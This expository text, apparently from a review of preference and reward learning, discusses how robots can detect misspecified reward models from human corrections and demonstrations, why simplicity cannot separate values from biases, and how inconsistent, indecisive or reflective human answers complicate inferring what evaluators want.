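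In a user study, 12 people corrected a robot on four tasks. When the robot lacked the feature they were correcting, the new method kept it significantly closer to the desired behaviour than the usual method did, but the two methods did not differ significantly when the robot had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot as better at understanding or completing the task, perhaps because ignoring a correction does not teach the robot what the person wanted.

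Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extend the idea to demonstrations. The program keeps a joint belief about the weights w and β, and updates it by

new belief in (w, β) ∝ P(demonstration given w, β) × old belief in (w, β).

Fixing the length of w at 1 makes the values of β comparable across different weights. If some set of weights explains the demonstration well, the robot's belief concentrates there at a high β. If none does, the belief spreads over all the weights at low values of β, and the robot can stop and ask for help.

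Twelve people showed a robot how to move a cup. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people avoided the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they avoided their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low for every set of weights.

The researchers then changed the starting position so that some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. From one such path, the robot confidently inferred that the person cared about the laptop. The robot also had trouble learning that people wanted the cup kept close to the table, even though its model included that feature. By the robot's measure, the best way to do this was to lower the cup immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, which looked like noise. The robot could not identify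 this preference from a single demonstration, but it could from all 12 together.

The check weakens as the reward model becomes more flexible, because some version of a flexible reward can explain almost any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues recommend collecting more varied data. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish missing features from a wrong choice rule.

### Faults outside the queries

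None of these checks can detect a fault in the model if the queries leave out the cases that would expose it. In the table of seven ratings, the residuals revealed the threshold because some clearances were above it and some were below. If all of them had been on one side, a line would have fitted perfectly, and more ratings on that side, a neural network and a measured noise ceiling would all have confirmed the fit.

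Random queries can miss a fault in the model. If one query in a hundred would expose the fault, a random set of 100 queries misses it 37% of the time. Even when one such query comes up, the designer may dismiss a single surprising answer as noise.

A designer can look for the most harmful faults by testing the robot's planned behaviour. After each fit, the evaluator could compare the path that has the highest learned reward to one she has already approved. An evaluator who watched the failing robots in Tien and colleagues' experiments would probably have noticed the mistake immediately. The test works only if she can see what is wrong, and it covers only the scenes where the designer runs it.

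### Indifference or inattention

A check can find a misfit without showing the designer what to change. Agrawal and colleagues fixed the linear model by adding a bonus for humans as a feature, but that bonus could also represent a nonlinear reward, or a choice rule in which a person's value depends on who is in the other group. When one group has only humans and the other only animals, all three descriptions can predict the same choices.

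The choice of explanation matters more when one concerns the evaluator's values and the other a mistake. In the model of Merker and colleagues, which has a separate β for each feature, the answers determine only the product of a feature's β and its weight. For example, path A has 30 cm of clearance and takes 10 seconds, and path B has 10 cm and takes 6 seconds. Two evaluators both give each second a weight of −0.25 and attend fully to time.

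| Evaluator | Weight on clearance | β for clearance | Product | Chance of picking A | Better path for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not care about the laptop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 27% | B |
| Cares but is not watching it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27% | A |

The product is zero for both evaluators, so ordinary queries cannot distinguish them. But the robot has to treat them differently, because if it mistakes either evaluator for the other, that evaluator loses 1.

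Merker and colleagues describe asking an evaluator to focus on a particular feature as a causal intervention. Suppose the robot asks both evaluators to watch the laptop, and this raises their β for clearance to 1. The first still picks A 27% of the time, but the second now picks it 73% of the time. After 11 answers, the majority choice would correctly identify the evaluator about 95% of the time.

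This works only if the request changes what the evaluator notices without changing what she values or leading her to give the answer she thinks is expected. An evaluator who does not care about the laptop might pick the wide path just because the robot mentioned the laptop. The program would then infer a concern she does not have.

### Why simplicity does not settle the question

This ambiguity extends to every explanation that combines values with a way of acting on them. Suppose we know exactly what a person would do in every situation. We could say that she has certain values and makes certain errors in pursuing them. We could also say that she has the opposite values and always acts against them, or that she wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. All three explanations fit every observation, so watching her in new situations cannot rule any of them out.

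*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour cannot be relied on to separate her true values from badly wrong ones. Suppose we measure simplicity by the length of a computer program, and we start with a program that contains her true values and her true way of planning. We can put a minus sign in front of the values and another in the planner to cancel it. The new program produces the same behaviour and is only a few symbols longer.

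A similar program can describe her as someone who never makes a mistake. It calculates what she would do, then rewards exactly that. This also adds only a little code, and a robot that accepted the explanation would treat all her errors as things she wanted.

We therefore need assumptions about people that their behaviour alone cannot justify. The Bradley-Terry model with a positive β already assumes that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, which rules out a person who always acts against her values. Few would object to that. It is harder to decide between plausible explanations, such as that an evaluator likes slow trips or that she wrongly believes fast trips spill coffee.

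*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tests whether a program can learn how people plan instead of assuming a particular bias. The program uses a differentiable planner, which it can adjust step by step to match demonstrations. Learning the planner could lead to better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a differentiable one did much more harm than this benefit could offset. The paper recommends combining learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

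A designer can also gather evidence about planning in a task where the values are known. Before the real task, the evaluator could play a practice game in which she gains 1 point for each 10 cm of clearance and loses 0.25 points for each second. If she picks path A 73% of the time in the game but only 27% of the time in the real task, she can take clearance into account and probably cares little about this laptop. If she picks A only 27% of the time in both, she may be overlooking clearance. This inference assumes that she is as attentive in the real task as in the game.

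### Which answer counts

So far, we have assumed that the evaluator has a fixed set of values for the designer to find. Work by Boerstler and colleagues weakens this assumption. Only 5 of the 52 people in its larger study answered every repeated pair of patients consistently. Their inconsistent answers took longer on average than their consistent ones, so haste is an unlikely cause. People were less consistent when a linear model fitted to their answers gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley-Terry model would predict.

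Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. Models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule without error agreed on 89%. The researchers take this as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

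But a person with fixed values and noisy answers would also produce session models that differ from each other, and the simulated person answered without noise. A fairer baseline would be a simulated person with fixed weights who makes as many random errors as the real participant.

Repeating a question within a session as well as between sessions could separate these possibilities. Suppose one person picks patient X 85% of the time, independently on each occasion. Another has a firm view in every session, but favours X in only 85% of sessions. For both people, answers from different sessions agree 74.5% of the time. Within a session, the first person's answers still agree 74.5% of the time, while the second person's always agree. If the second person switches back and forth between sessions, mood is a likely explanation, but they may have changed their mind if they switch once and never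 return.

An inconsistent answer can also mean that a person does not want to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in the first group had to choose a patient, and the 62 in the second could ask for a coin flip instead.

| Group | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
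| Had to choose | 83% |
| Could ask for a coin flip, ignoring those requests | 89% |
| Could ask for a coin flip, splitting those requests equally | 77% |

If people asked for a coin flip only when they saw the patients as equal, and chose at random when they had to choose, the first and last figures should be about the same. McElfresh and colleagues found a significant difference, but their test treated all the answers as independent even though each person gave 15. They suggest other reasons for wanting a coin flip, such as each patient having a different advantage or neither seeming good enough.

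If an evaluator is equally likely to choose a path with 10 cm more clearance or one that is 4 seconds faster, fitting a linear reward model to her answers gives the two advantages equal value. To check whether she values them equally, the robot could let her answer "flip a coin" and then make the slower path a second faster. If she valued the original paths equally, she should now lean towards the improved one. If she asks for a coin flip as often as before, an exchange rate of 4 seconds per 10 cm may be more precise than her actual preference.

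### Asking again, asking why and asking her to reconsider

When an evaluator picks the slower of two otherwise equal paths, retesting her, asking her to explain her choice, and asking her to reflect on it can reveal different things. Reflection means giving her the relevant facts, showing her what the robot has inferred, and letting her answer again.

| Why she picks the slower path | Asked again | Asked why | Asked to reconsider |
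|---|---|---|---|
| She likes slow trips | Same answer | Says she likes them | Same answer |
| She thinks fast trips spill coffee | Same answer | Mentions spills | Picks the faster path once she learns that they do not |
| She has not noticed the time difference | May notice it or not | Does not mention time | Picks the faster path if she minds waiting |
| She hardly cares which path it takes | Answer varies | Says it was a close call | Answer may still vary |

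Retesting doesn't require the evaluator to understand her own judgments, and it is the only one of the three methods that measures how noisy her answers are. But it cannot reveal a mistake she makes every time. Her explanation can, but only if she knows what influenced her and reports it. Some participants in the kidney interviews instead gave the policy they would recommend.

Reflection can reveal the most about what is wrong with the model, because the evaluator can reject what the robot has inferred. It also gives the designer the most influence over her. Seeing her past answers may make her want to look consistent, and a warning about the laptop may persuade her that she should care about it. The designer could describe the same facts to different people in different words and check whether their revised answers depend on the wording.

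When the answers before and after reflection differ, the designer has to decide which to use, and the reason for the change matters. If the evaluator changed her answer because she learned that fast trips do not spill, the second answer is better informed. If she was tired the first time and rested the second, the second answer is probably more careful. But if she hears a good argument for each side and gives a different answer after each, neither answer is obviously the right one.

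Boerstler and colleagues suggest that the effort should depend on the stakes. If someone wavers between a candy bar and a piece of fruit, asking once may be enough. For a decision about who receives a kidney, they recommend repeating difficult questions at different times. They also note that the choice matters to the patients even if the decision-maker is indifferent between them.
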